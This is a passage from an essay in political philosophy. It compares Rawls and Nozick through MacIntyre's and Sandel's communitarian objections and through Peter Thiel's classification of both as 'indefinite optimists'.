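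If the original position led to principles that allowed slavery, Rawls would conclude that he had described it wrongly and would change the description. Nozick mentions this mutual adjustment of principles and set-up in a parenthesis and says that he is ignoring it. But it is Rawls's answer to the second half of the dilemma, because his principles are supported not only by the agreement but also by the convictions that shaped the original position and by their fit with our other judgements.

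Nozick says that a theory that relies on a process must start from something that is not itself the outcome of a process, and this demand can also be used against him. His own theory starts from the claim that individuals have rights regardless of what happened in the past. If such a claim is good enough to found a theory, then by his reasoning the theory shouldn't make it impossible for another claim of this kind to settle who may keep what. Yet in his theory, a starving woman's need never by itself gives her a claim to her neighbour's food. Nozick would answer that the neighbour's rights exclude such a claim. That may be so, but then he is relying on the rights, and the general point about processes adds nothing to his argument.

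### MacIntyre's two citizens

Alasdair MacIntyre wanted to revive Aristotle's idea that ethics depends on understanding what a good human life is. In *After Virtue* (1981), he argues that modern people have only fragments of older moral traditions, so their moral arguments never end. Each side reasons validly, but nobody has a way to weigh one side's premises against the other's.

MacIntyre's chapter on justice begins with two citizens, A and B. A might be a shopkeeper, a police officer or a builder. He has struggled to save for a small house, his children's college fees and his parents' medical care, and rising taxes now threaten these plans. He thinks he has a right to what he earned. B might be a social worker or someone who inherited money. She is troubled by how arbitrarily wealth and opportunity are distributed, and by how little the poor can do about it. She thinks inequality is justified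 only if it benefits the poor, so she votes for higher taxes to pay for welfare.

MacIntyre allows that A and B may vote alike in prosperous times, when the government can afford B's programmes without threatening A's plans. When it can't, A appeals to what people have acquired and B to what people need, and MacIntyre thinks their society has no rational way to compare the two. He treats Nozick's theory as a philosopher's version of A's position and Rawls's as a version of B's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he thinks each theory follows reasonably from its premises, and each side can point out the other's flaws but can't defend itself.

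This seems too pessimistic about the philosophers. Nozick's objection that Rawls treats people's talents as a common resource appeals to the separateness of persons, which Rawls also accepts, and Rawls clarified his view in reply. The citizens, A and B, might also be able to compromise. Most of the student groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments agreed on a minimum income with no further limit on inequality, which A and B might both be able to accept. MacIntyre could correctly answer that a compromise doesn't show which of them is right, but people often compromise because they think both sides have a point.

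MacIntyre's more original claim is that Nozick and Rawls both leave out what people deserve, which matters to A and B. A thinks he *deserves* his savings because he worked hard for them, and B thinks the poor do not deserve to be poor. MacIntyre suggests that this is why both call their complaints matters of justice, and not just of loss or hardship.

Nozick would defend A's savings, but for a different reason than A's. If A saved $60,000 from ten years of night shifts and his neighbour inherited the same sum, their claims would be equally good on Nozick's theory. Rawls would support the taxes B favours, but also for a different reason than B's. B may well feel more strongly about a woman born into poverty than about a man who gambled away a good income, but the difference principle does not rank the two by what they deserve.

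MacIntyre is right that Nozick and Rawls both argue openly that shares need not track desert. Ordinary people do think in terms of desert, as the students did when they argued about how much people deserve to keep. But MacIntyre believes that desert makes sense only among people who share an understanding of what they are trying to achieve. A fishing crew may be able to agree on who deserves a bonus, since they all know what a good catch is and who helped bring it in. The citizens of a modern country have no such common task, and they can't say how much a nurse deserves compared with a professional poker player. This gives Rawls a good reason not to base taxes on desert.

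Rawls keeps a more modest idea of desert. He points out that people may say the losing team deserved to win a match, although nobody doubts that the winners are entitled to the trophy. In his later restatement he also says that people can deserve rewards under fair public rules, as a player may deserve a prize, but only once such rules exist. MacIntyre would find this inadequate, because A thinks he deserved his savings before any legislator decided on a tax rate.

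### Shipwrecked strangers

MacIntyre attributes the absence of desert in both books to a picture of society he finds in each. In that picture, individuals with their own interests come first, and only then do they work out rules for living together. He compares them to strangers shipwrecked on an island, who need rules that will keep each of them as safe as possible. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a teaching outline of the book, summarizes his charge that both men see society as an aggregate and miss the shared task of a just society.

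Other liberals did use this sort of story. Shapiro (1990), in *Political Criticism*, mentions Ronald Dworkin's castaways, who divide an island's resources by auction, and Bruce Ackerman's settlers, who arrive on an empty planet by spaceship and argue about how to run it. Shapiro reports that many suspect such stories contain hidden assumptions about what a good community is.

The word "aggregate" fits Nozick almost literally. On his theory, if the distribution of holdings on Earth is just, and so is the distribution on a planet of a distant star, then the two together are also just. He calls principles with this property "aggregative". As Mack puts it in his anniversary essay on Nozick, one starts with particular holdings and asks whether Jones is entitled to her car, without first judging society as a whole. Rawls instead starts with the basic institutions and works out what each person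 may claim under them.

MacIntyre is also quick to find hidden agreement between opponents. In a 1982 review, the British socialist Peter Sedgwick notes that MacIntyre pairs Rawls with Nozick much as he pairs Sartre with the sociologist Erving Goffman, and that he finds even Marxism allied to radical individualism. If nearly every modern theory makes the same mistake, the fact that Rawls and Nozick both make it is weak evidence of any particular similarity between them.

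### Sandel and the self behind the veil

Michael Sandel developed a related criticism in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), aimed mainly at Rawls. Rawls supposes that people can still choose when the veil hides their aims and attachments. Sandel thinks this implies that people could lose those aims and attachments and remain the same people. He objects that some attachments are part of who we are, and that we discover them more than we choose them. A woman who learns what her faith or her country means to her may find that she has obligations she never agreed to.

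Sandel also uses Nozick against Rawls. Nozick objected that the difference principle uses talented people as means to other people's benefit. Sandel thinks Rawls could answer this only if the people who benefit were fellow members of the talented people's community, rather than simply other people. He argues that Rawls's picture of the person has no room for such a community.

Rawls answered the first point, that the veil describes what people are, in 1985. He said that reasoning behind the veil commits us to no theory of the self, just as playing Monopoly doesn't commit us to believing that we are landlords in a desperate struggle. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle whether people should set their deepest loyalties aside when they choose principles, so Sandel can still object that they shouldn't.

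The parties in Rawls's original position are indifferent to one another, but Rawls expects people who grow up in his just society to develop a sense of justice. Nozick suggests putting those people into a second original position, raising another generation under the principles they choose, and repeating the process. He thinks this might produce more egalitarian principles. If later groups keep choosing different principles, Rawls would have to explain why the first group's choice should be final.

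Sandel's objection to the veil does not apply directly to Nozick, since nobody in Nozick's theory has to forget anything. The Chamberlain fans know that they love basketball, and the members of a religious commune know what they believe. But the point about obligations does apply to him. In Nozick's theory, other people may force me to respect their rights, keep my agreements and make good what I owe for past wrongs, but not to support my parents or my country merely because they are mine.

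Nozick can answer that he is discussing only what others may force me to do. A son may have a duty to look after his mother even if no government may make him do it. This greatly weakens the objection, though not for those who think the state should enforce some obligations of membership, such as helping to pay for the country's schools.

*After Virtue's Critique of Liberalism* (Rondel, 2024) quotes MacIntyre's example of Americans who deny any responsibility for the effects of slavery by saying that they never owned slaves. Nozick's principle of rectification could require them to give up part of what they have, if it came to them through slavery. But they would owe this because of where their property came from, so a citizen who had inherited nothing from slavery would owe nothing as an American. MacIntyre thinks that people inherit debts from their families, cities and nations along with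 their identities, so this citizen would still have a debt.

### The state of nature and the ties people choose

The charge that both men start from isolated individuals is less fair to Rawls than to Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Rawls as assigning "a certain primacy to the social". He thinks that without a society people would have only undeveloped capacities for reason, morality and even language, so they could not choose whether to belong to one. He therefore begins with basic institutions, such as the constitution, the law of property and the family, which shape people's aims as well as their incomes. He does not include religions among these institutions, because societies can do without any particular one.

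Rawls therefore gives no moral weight to the state of nature, the imagined condition without government, whereas Nozick begins there. He supposes that people hire firms to protect their rights, and that one firm becomes dominant in each territory. This firm stops outsiders from enforcing their own rights by unreliable methods and compensates them with protection. The result is a minimal state that nobody planned and no general contract founded. Shapiro describes this as a hypothetical social contract, which blurs the difference from Rawls. Nozick's people sign separate contracts with firms, knowing what they own and want, while Rawls's parties make a single agreement without knowing either.

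People in Nozick's state of nature may have families, languages and customs, and lack only a government. So Rawls's point about undeveloped capacities does little to weaken Nozick's argument. Rawls's other claim matters more, and Nozick rejects it. It holds that property rights depend on institutions that principles of justice must first assess.

Nozick answers the picture of strangers with his framework for utopia, in which communities may be as close-knit as their members like. It would even let people who accept MacIntyre's argument withdraw, as far as possible, into communities where the older morality can survive, which is what he advises according to the Internet Encyclopedia. MacIntyre wants communities that pursue a shared good, not community for its own sake ("many types of community are nastily oppressive", he writes). He thinks that a supposedly neutral liberal order makes such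 communities hard to build and keep. Adverse selection, which can ruin a village's shared medical fund, gives this view some support. But he needs to explain how a state that promoted one view of the good life would treat people who rejected it.

Rawls and Nozick both believe that a government may not impose one view of the good life on everyone. Rondel thinks that MacIntyre's case against liberalism depends on his attack on this claim to neutrality. Both also think of persons as separate, although Mack complains that Rawls immediately weakens the idea by admitting that he has stated it too strongly. A classification in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* suggests another similarity, in that liberal theories accept the results of people's free actions except where those results depend on factors the theory treats as arbitrary. Rawls counts family background and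 natural talent among these factors, while Nozick would not correct for either.

Rawls's and Nozick's starting points only sound alike, because Rawls designed the original position to remove the bargaining advantages that people keep in Nozick's state of nature. Both also trust a process, but this similarity is mostly in the wording too. Rawls's process is an imagined agreement that he is willing to redesign, while Nozick's consists of real transactions.

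MacIntyre would trace the neutrality Rawls and Nozick share to doubt, since he thinks modern people no longer believe that reason can show which life is best. If he were right, Rawls and Nozick would have a common answer to one part of the uncertainty about the future discussed in this comparison. But Rawls starts from the fact that citizens disagree, and they could go on disagreeing even if some of them knew the truth. Nozick allows that one kind of life may be objectively best for each person, but still denies that anyone may force a person to live it.

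## Thiel's classification of Rawls and Nozick

MacIntyre thinks Rawls and Nozick resemble each other because modern people have lost a shared idea of the good life. Peter Thiel thinks it is because they have lost any definite idea of the future. Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was Facebook's first outside investor. In 2012 he taught a course on start-up companies at Stanford University, and a student, Blake Masters, posted notes online as *Peter Thiel's CS183* (2012). In the thirteenth class, according to the notes, Thiel sorted countries, occupations and philosophers by their attitude to the future. Thiel and Masters turned the notes into a book, *Zero to One* (2014), which has a longer passage on Rawls and Nozick.

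### The grid

Thiel begins by asking whether successful founders are skilful or lucky. An experiment could settle this only if someone could start Facebook a thousand times under identical conditions, so he turns to what people believe about luck and about the future. Optimists expect the future to be better than the present, and pessimists expect it to be worse. People with a definite view ("determinate" in the lecture) think they can know what is coming and control it, while people with an indefinite view think too much depends on chance. This gives four combinations, with Thiel's examples:

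| | Definite | Indefinite |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic** | The United States up to the 1960s; engineering and art; Hegel and Marx | The United States from 1982 to 2007; law and finance; Rawls and Nozick |
| **Pessimistic** | China; wartime rationing; Plato and Aristotle | Japan since the 1990s, and Europe; insurance; Epicurus and Lucretius |

Someone with a definite view of the future chooses the best thing to do and commits to it, while someone with an indefinite view diversifies. For example, a student might join a dozen clubs so that something on her résumé will suit any career. Pessimists save more than optimists, who see less need to.

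Thiel writes in *Zero to One* that every combination except indefinite optimism can work. Definite optimists build the future they have in mind, definite pessimists copy what others have built, and indefinite pessimists have their low expectations met. But indefinite optimists expect improvement that nobody is working on. In the lecture he describes a chain of investment in which nobody has an idea of what to build. A founder sells his company and gives the money to a bank because he doesn't know what to do with it. The bank passes it to investment funds, which spread it over shares in many companies, and those companies concentrate on generating cash to return to investors.

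Thiel's heroes are people with plans. His favourite example is John Reber, a schoolteacher who proposed in the 1940s to build two dams across San Francisco Bay, turn parts of it into freshwater lakes and create 20,000 acres of land by filling in other parts. Congress held hearings, and army engineers built a scale model of the bay that covered an acre and a half. Tests showed the plan would not work, but Thiel admires people for testing it.

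### From an unknowable future to fair procedures

Thiel's reason for putting Rawls and Nozick among the indefinite optimists runs roughly like this:

1. If people can't know the future, they can't know which projects are worth carrying out.
2. They therefore think less about what to do and more about finding the right process for deciding.
3. If they are also optimists, they trust that following the process will make things better. Thiel's example is law, where people apply rules without aiming at any particular result.
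4. Rawls and Nozick both recommend processes and expect good to come of them, so they are indefinite optimists.

Thiel describes each man's view in one sentence of the lecture. Rawls's is the "socialistic version", in which there should be a welfare state because people would want one behind a veil of ignorance. Nozick's is the libertarian version, in which nobody really knows anything, so people must be free to "stumble upon success".

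*War of Indefinites*, a January 2015 essay in First Things by the theologian Peter Leithart, quotes at length the passage on Rawls and Nozick from Thiel's book. Thiel writes that under the veil of ignorance, fair political reasoning is supposedly impossible for anyone who knows the world as it concretely exists, and that Rawls dreamed of a society with "lots of fairness but little dynamism". Nozick, he says, allowed any voluntary exchange and thought no pattern noble enough to justify coercion. Thiel finds no concrete idea of a good society in either. He concludes that Americans exaggerate the quarrel between egalitarians and libertarians, since almost everyone shares their indefinite attitude.

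Leithart calls this a "neat, illuminating theory". In his view, Rawls and Nozick had no definite vision of the social good and so reduced justice to fair procedures and following the rules. He traces the fault to their eschatology, their beliefs about where history is going. But a Baptist, a Marxist and a Buddhist may each have a definite belief about where history is going and still agree to live under the same fair laws.

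The fourth step of Thiel's argument has the same weakness. Even if everyone who thinks the future unknowable turns to procedures, it doesn't follow that everyone who turns to procedures thinks the future unknowable. For example, a brother and sister might toss a coin to divide their parents' furniture even though they know exactly what is in both lots.

Even if one of Rawls's parties read an accurate history of the next five centuries with all the names removed, she could not tell which person in it was her. Her uncertainty is easy to confuse with uncertainty about the future because the veil does involve choosing rules in advance. Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2026) introduces the veil to law students through the ex ante perspective, which means judging a rule by looking forward rather than back at a past dispute. Someone who looks forward usually doesn't know how things will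 turn out, so she can seem to be in the same position as someone behind the veil.

*Book Review: Zero to One* interprets Thiel as saying that Rawls and Nozick both cared about the fairness of processes and not about outcomes. This description is wrong about Rawls, whose difference principle Nozick attacked for judging rules by their outcomes.

### How definite Rawls is

Thiel is partly right, since the veil keeps Rawls's parties from knowing how rich their society is or what its culture is like. But the legislators who later write its tax laws know both.

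The charge of "little dynamism" rests on Rawls's phrase "inherently stable", which Thiel quotes. Rawls calls a conception of justice stable if people who grow up under it come to care enough about justice to resist the temptation to cheat. A tax system that works only while inspectors watch everybody would be unstable in this sense. Rawls says stability does not mean that institutions stay the same, and he expects a just society to rearrange them as circumstances change. A country that replaced all its power stations, halved its working week and rewrote its company law within thirty years could be stable, as long as it stayed just and its citizens kept supporting just arrangements.

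Rawls's views on saving are better evidence of how he thinks about the future. In the later version of his theory, the parties choose the savings rate they would want all earlier generations to have followed. He calls this the just savings principle. Savings include knowledge, skills and culture as well as factories and machines. The rate is low while a society is poor and rises as it grows richer. Once just institutions are secure, people need only maintain what they have. Rawls gives no figures, but a society might, for example, save 5% of its income at first, 15% later, and in the end only enough to replace what wears out.

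In his lecture, Thiel treats low saving and low investment as signs of indefinite optimism, because people who think progress will come by itself see no need to provide for it. He contrasts American savings of about 4% with Chinese savings of close to 40%. By this measure Rawls is not an indefinite optimist, because he doesn't assume that later generations will be better off whatever anyone does, and he makes saving for them a duty of justice.

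Thiel has a better case about the end of the process. Rawls thought that a just society does not need great wealth, which beyond some point is more likely to be a distraction, and that people want meaningful work in free association with others. He later said that justice is compatible with John Stuart Mill's stationary state, an economy that has stopped accumulating capital. A reader who hopes for a cure for dementia or for very cheap energy may well find this unambitious. Rawls neither forbids nor requires growth. Still, he explains when and why a society may stop accumulating, so he has a fairly definite view of the long run, and Thiel's real disagreement is with the content of that view.

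The lecture's line about the welfare state is mistaken as an account of Rawls's mature position. In the restatement of his theory, Rawls rejected welfare-state capitalism because it lets a small group own nearly all the capital and then makes payments to those who lose out. He accepted market socialism and also property-owning democracy, a term he borrowed from the economist James Meade. A property-owning democracy spreads capital and skills widely from the beginning, so that fewer people need such payments.

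Suppose a town of a thousand families has a factory worth $100 million. In a welfare state, one family might own the whole factory and pay taxes that fund benefits for the rest. In a property-owning democracy, the government would spread ownership over two or three generations, until the average family had about $100,000 of capital and some influence over how the town's business was run. It would do this mainly by taxing large inheritances and gifts and by giving every child a good education. Rawls also wanted public funding for elections, so that the rich could not buy them, and he considered replacing income tax with a flat tax on what people spend.

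Thiel could answer that these are institutions, not inventions, and Rawls indeed proposed nothing like the dams in San Francisco Bay. But this standard would also exclude Marx, whom Thiel puts among the definite optimists. Marx mocked the idea of writing recipes for "the cook-shops of the future" and gave few details of a communist society. Hegel, in the same quadrant, wrote that philosophy always arrives too late to teach the world how it ought to be. Marx did forecast where history was heading. Rawls didn't forecast that anyone would reach the society he described, but he described it closely. Thiel's word "definite" covers both forecasting and designing, so Rawls looks indefinite only if we require a forecast.

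### Who pays for a great project

Rawls did consider public projects that justice does not require, such as an opera house or a flight to the moon. Following the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, he imagined a special part of government, the exchange branch, in which representatives vote on such proposals. Each proposal must include a plan for sharing its cost, and it passes only if everyone, or nearly everyone, accepts it.

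Suppose a dam would cost $1 billion in a region of a million people. It would be worth $5,000 to each of 300,000 people and nothing to the rest. The total benefit is $1.5 billion, so the dam is worth building. A flat charge of $1,000 per person would fail, because 700,000 people would pay for something they don't want. But if the 300,000 supporters paid about $3,333 each, they would all gain and nobody else would lose, so the proposal could pass.

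In practice this would be a severe obstacle. Supporters would have a reason to understate how much they wanted the dam, and charging only the enthusiasts for a project like the Apollo programme would be hopeless. A government could still pay for such a project out of general taxes if it served national defence or the long-term interests of the poorest. Otherwise Rawls would make the great state projects that Thiel admires much harder to carry out. Thiel could fairly object to this, and the objection would be stronger than the one he makes. But Rawls's reason is that it is unfair to make some citizens pay for benefits that only others want, and he would think so even if the engineers could guarantee that the rocket would reach the moon.

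### Nozick with a perfect forecast

The lecture's sentence about Nozick fits his filter argument for the framework well. In that argument he expects good results from trial and error but refuses to describe them, so he deserves the label "indefinite optimist" as much as anyone does.

But his other two routes to the framework depend on differences between people, not on ignorance. Ann would still prefer the quiet village and Bob the sociable town even if they knew everything about the next hundred years.

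Nozick's main argument, the one from rights, does not depend on ignorance of the future. Suppose a forecaster who is never wrong announces that if the government forces ten thousand engineers to work on nuclear fusion for five years, they will succeed and everybody, including the engineers, will be richer by 2060. In his view, the government still may not force any engineer who would rather do something else. It may publish the forecast and ask for volunteers. The Chamberlain argument does not depend on ignorance either, since it would still hold if his fans had known on the first day of the season exactly how rich he would be at the end of it.

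Hayek fits the lecture's sentence better than Nozick does. He argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that the case for freedom rests chiefly on how little each of us knows, and that omniscience would leave little case for it. Nozick would lose only one argument if people were omniscient. The book's passage on Nozick, unlike the lecture's, describes his argument from rights. Thiel therefore gives two different accounts of why Nozick belongs in the same quadrant, and the one in the book does not support the classification.

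Nozick's framework does not discourage planning either, since the founder of a community may plan it in as much detail as she likes. A start-up, which Thiel calls "the largest endeavor over which you can have definite mastery", is this sort of group, with a plan that people join by choice and may abandon. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) points out, Thiel himself wanted floating settlements, independent of existing countries, that would compete in how well they governed. Such settlements would come close to Nozick's framework.

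Thiel's sharper criticism is of trial and error as a way to improve anything. He says in the lecture that evolution needs billions of years and involves a lot of carnage. In the book, he adds that small changes to existing things may lead to a local maximum but not to the global one, a line quoted in a sympathetic review in The New Atlantis. Similarly, a walker in fog who always steps uphill ends up on a hillock near a mountain. Thiel's example is Los Angeles, where people could have built a magnificent city from scratch in the early twentieth century but got sprawl because nobody had a grand plan.

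Nozick has a partial answer. His founders do not have to make small changes to the nearest community, because they can start a completely different one. This works for villages and companies but works badly for Los Angeles, where millions of people already live and dissatisfied residents cannot found a second city on the same site. People have more reason to plan before they build when the first attempt uses up the space for later ones.

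Founders also depend on trial and error more than Thiel's slogans suggest. *Book Review: Zero to One* quotes the investor Paul Graham, who guesses that in an average start-up he funds, 70% of the idea is new after three months. Thiel accepts that plans can change and objects only to having no plan.

### Indifference to the future, or disagreement about it

The lecture's best test case for all this is Robert Moses, the official who rebuilt much of New York. According to Masters's notes, Moses held twelve senior posts at once in the 1920s and bulldozed neighbourhoods to make way for parks and roads. People asked who would do such work well, not whether anyone should do it. That ended in 1965, when enough people protested against a highway he planned through Greenwich Village. Thiel presents this as a loss of faith in a future that people can plan.

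But the protesters could foresee the future quite clearly, since they knew that a highway would replace buildings they loved. They also had a definite plan of their own, which was to keep the buildings. New York needed a way to decide between the two plans, and better forecasts would not have provided one. Nozick would say that nobody may take the owners' houses without their consent. Rawls would want a fair political process in which the residents' votes counted as much as anyone's, within limits that protect their basic liberties. Both answers entitle the residents to a say in their own future, so neither philosopher is indifferent to it.

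Thiel's own alternative also raises the question of who decides. He hopes that monopolies will do the long-term planning, because firms in fierce competition cannot afford to. The Los Angeles Review of Books review *Zero to One by Blake Masters and Peter Thiel* complains that Thiel never settles who will control the new technology or how they will use it, and hardly mentions people who are not technology moguls. A woman who didn't know whether she would own the monopoly or serve coffee near its offices would want to know who would control the technology and how they would use it before she agreed to the plan. Thiel's grid doesn't cover her uncertainty, because both of its scales measure attitudes to the future.

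Basing a society's rules on one person's view of history is also risky because that view may change. Benn Steil's October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Fukuyama, Thiel, and the Revenge of the Last Man*, traces Thiel's opinion of Francis Fukuyama's claim that liberal democracy has no serious ideological rivals left. In 2012, the year of the lecture, Thiel said that the claim seemed very much true. By 2024 he said that Fukuyama had "got it completely wrong". Thiel deserves credit for changing his mind, but a constitution based on his earlier opinion would now need rewriting, unlike rules that people with many different expectations could accept.

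### Somebody still has to propose something

Thiel has a good reply, which is that a procedure can only select among the proposals people bring to it. Nozick's filter needs communities to filter, and Rawls's legislators need bills to vote on. If clever people spend their lives improving the rules of choice, there may be nothing worth choosing. *Zero to One* says, in another line quoted in The New Atlantis, that arguing over process has become a way to "endlessly defer making concrete plans". In the lecture, Thiel adds that a person can form a definite plan however uncertain the world is.

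He made a political version of this point in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* in December 2025, without mentioning Rawls or Nozick. He said the future has power as a political idea only if it looks different from the present. He thinks Europeans have only three pictures of such a future: Islamic law, Chinese-style surveillance, and the environmentalism of Greta Thunberg, "Greta with a bicycle". In his view, she has been winning because nobody offers a fourth. The three are caricatures, but he may be right that a party with a picture of the future will often beat one that offers only fair rules.

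Rawls and Nozick can accept this without changing their theories, since neither claims that fair rules are all a society needs, and both leave the proposals to citizens. Evidence that a public life centred on fairness makes people less inventive would weaken their theories. Thiel does think that progress slowed everywhere except in computing in the years when the two books came out. But in an April 2025 interview with the psychologist Jordan Peterson, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Why We Stopped Progressing* (2025), he put most weight on fear of dangerous technology, above all nuclear weapons, while saying that such changes always have many causes. Someone who turns against science because she can picture a nuclear war has a definite fear of the future, so this explanation has little to do with indefinite optimism.

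It also matters who bears the losses when bold plans fail. The Slate Star Codex review gives the example of a ten-step plan. A founder with a 90% chance of getting each step right will complete the plan about 35% of the time, but one with a 70% chance per step will succeed less than 3% of the time. Society may still gain a great deal from the few successes, and nobody knows for certain which sort of planner she is. Behind a veil that also hid their skill at planning, people might want many bold plans and a decent income for those whose plans fail. Nozick would forbid taking money from successful founders to fund that income, but the guarantee might encourage more people to attempt the kind of project Thiel wants to see.
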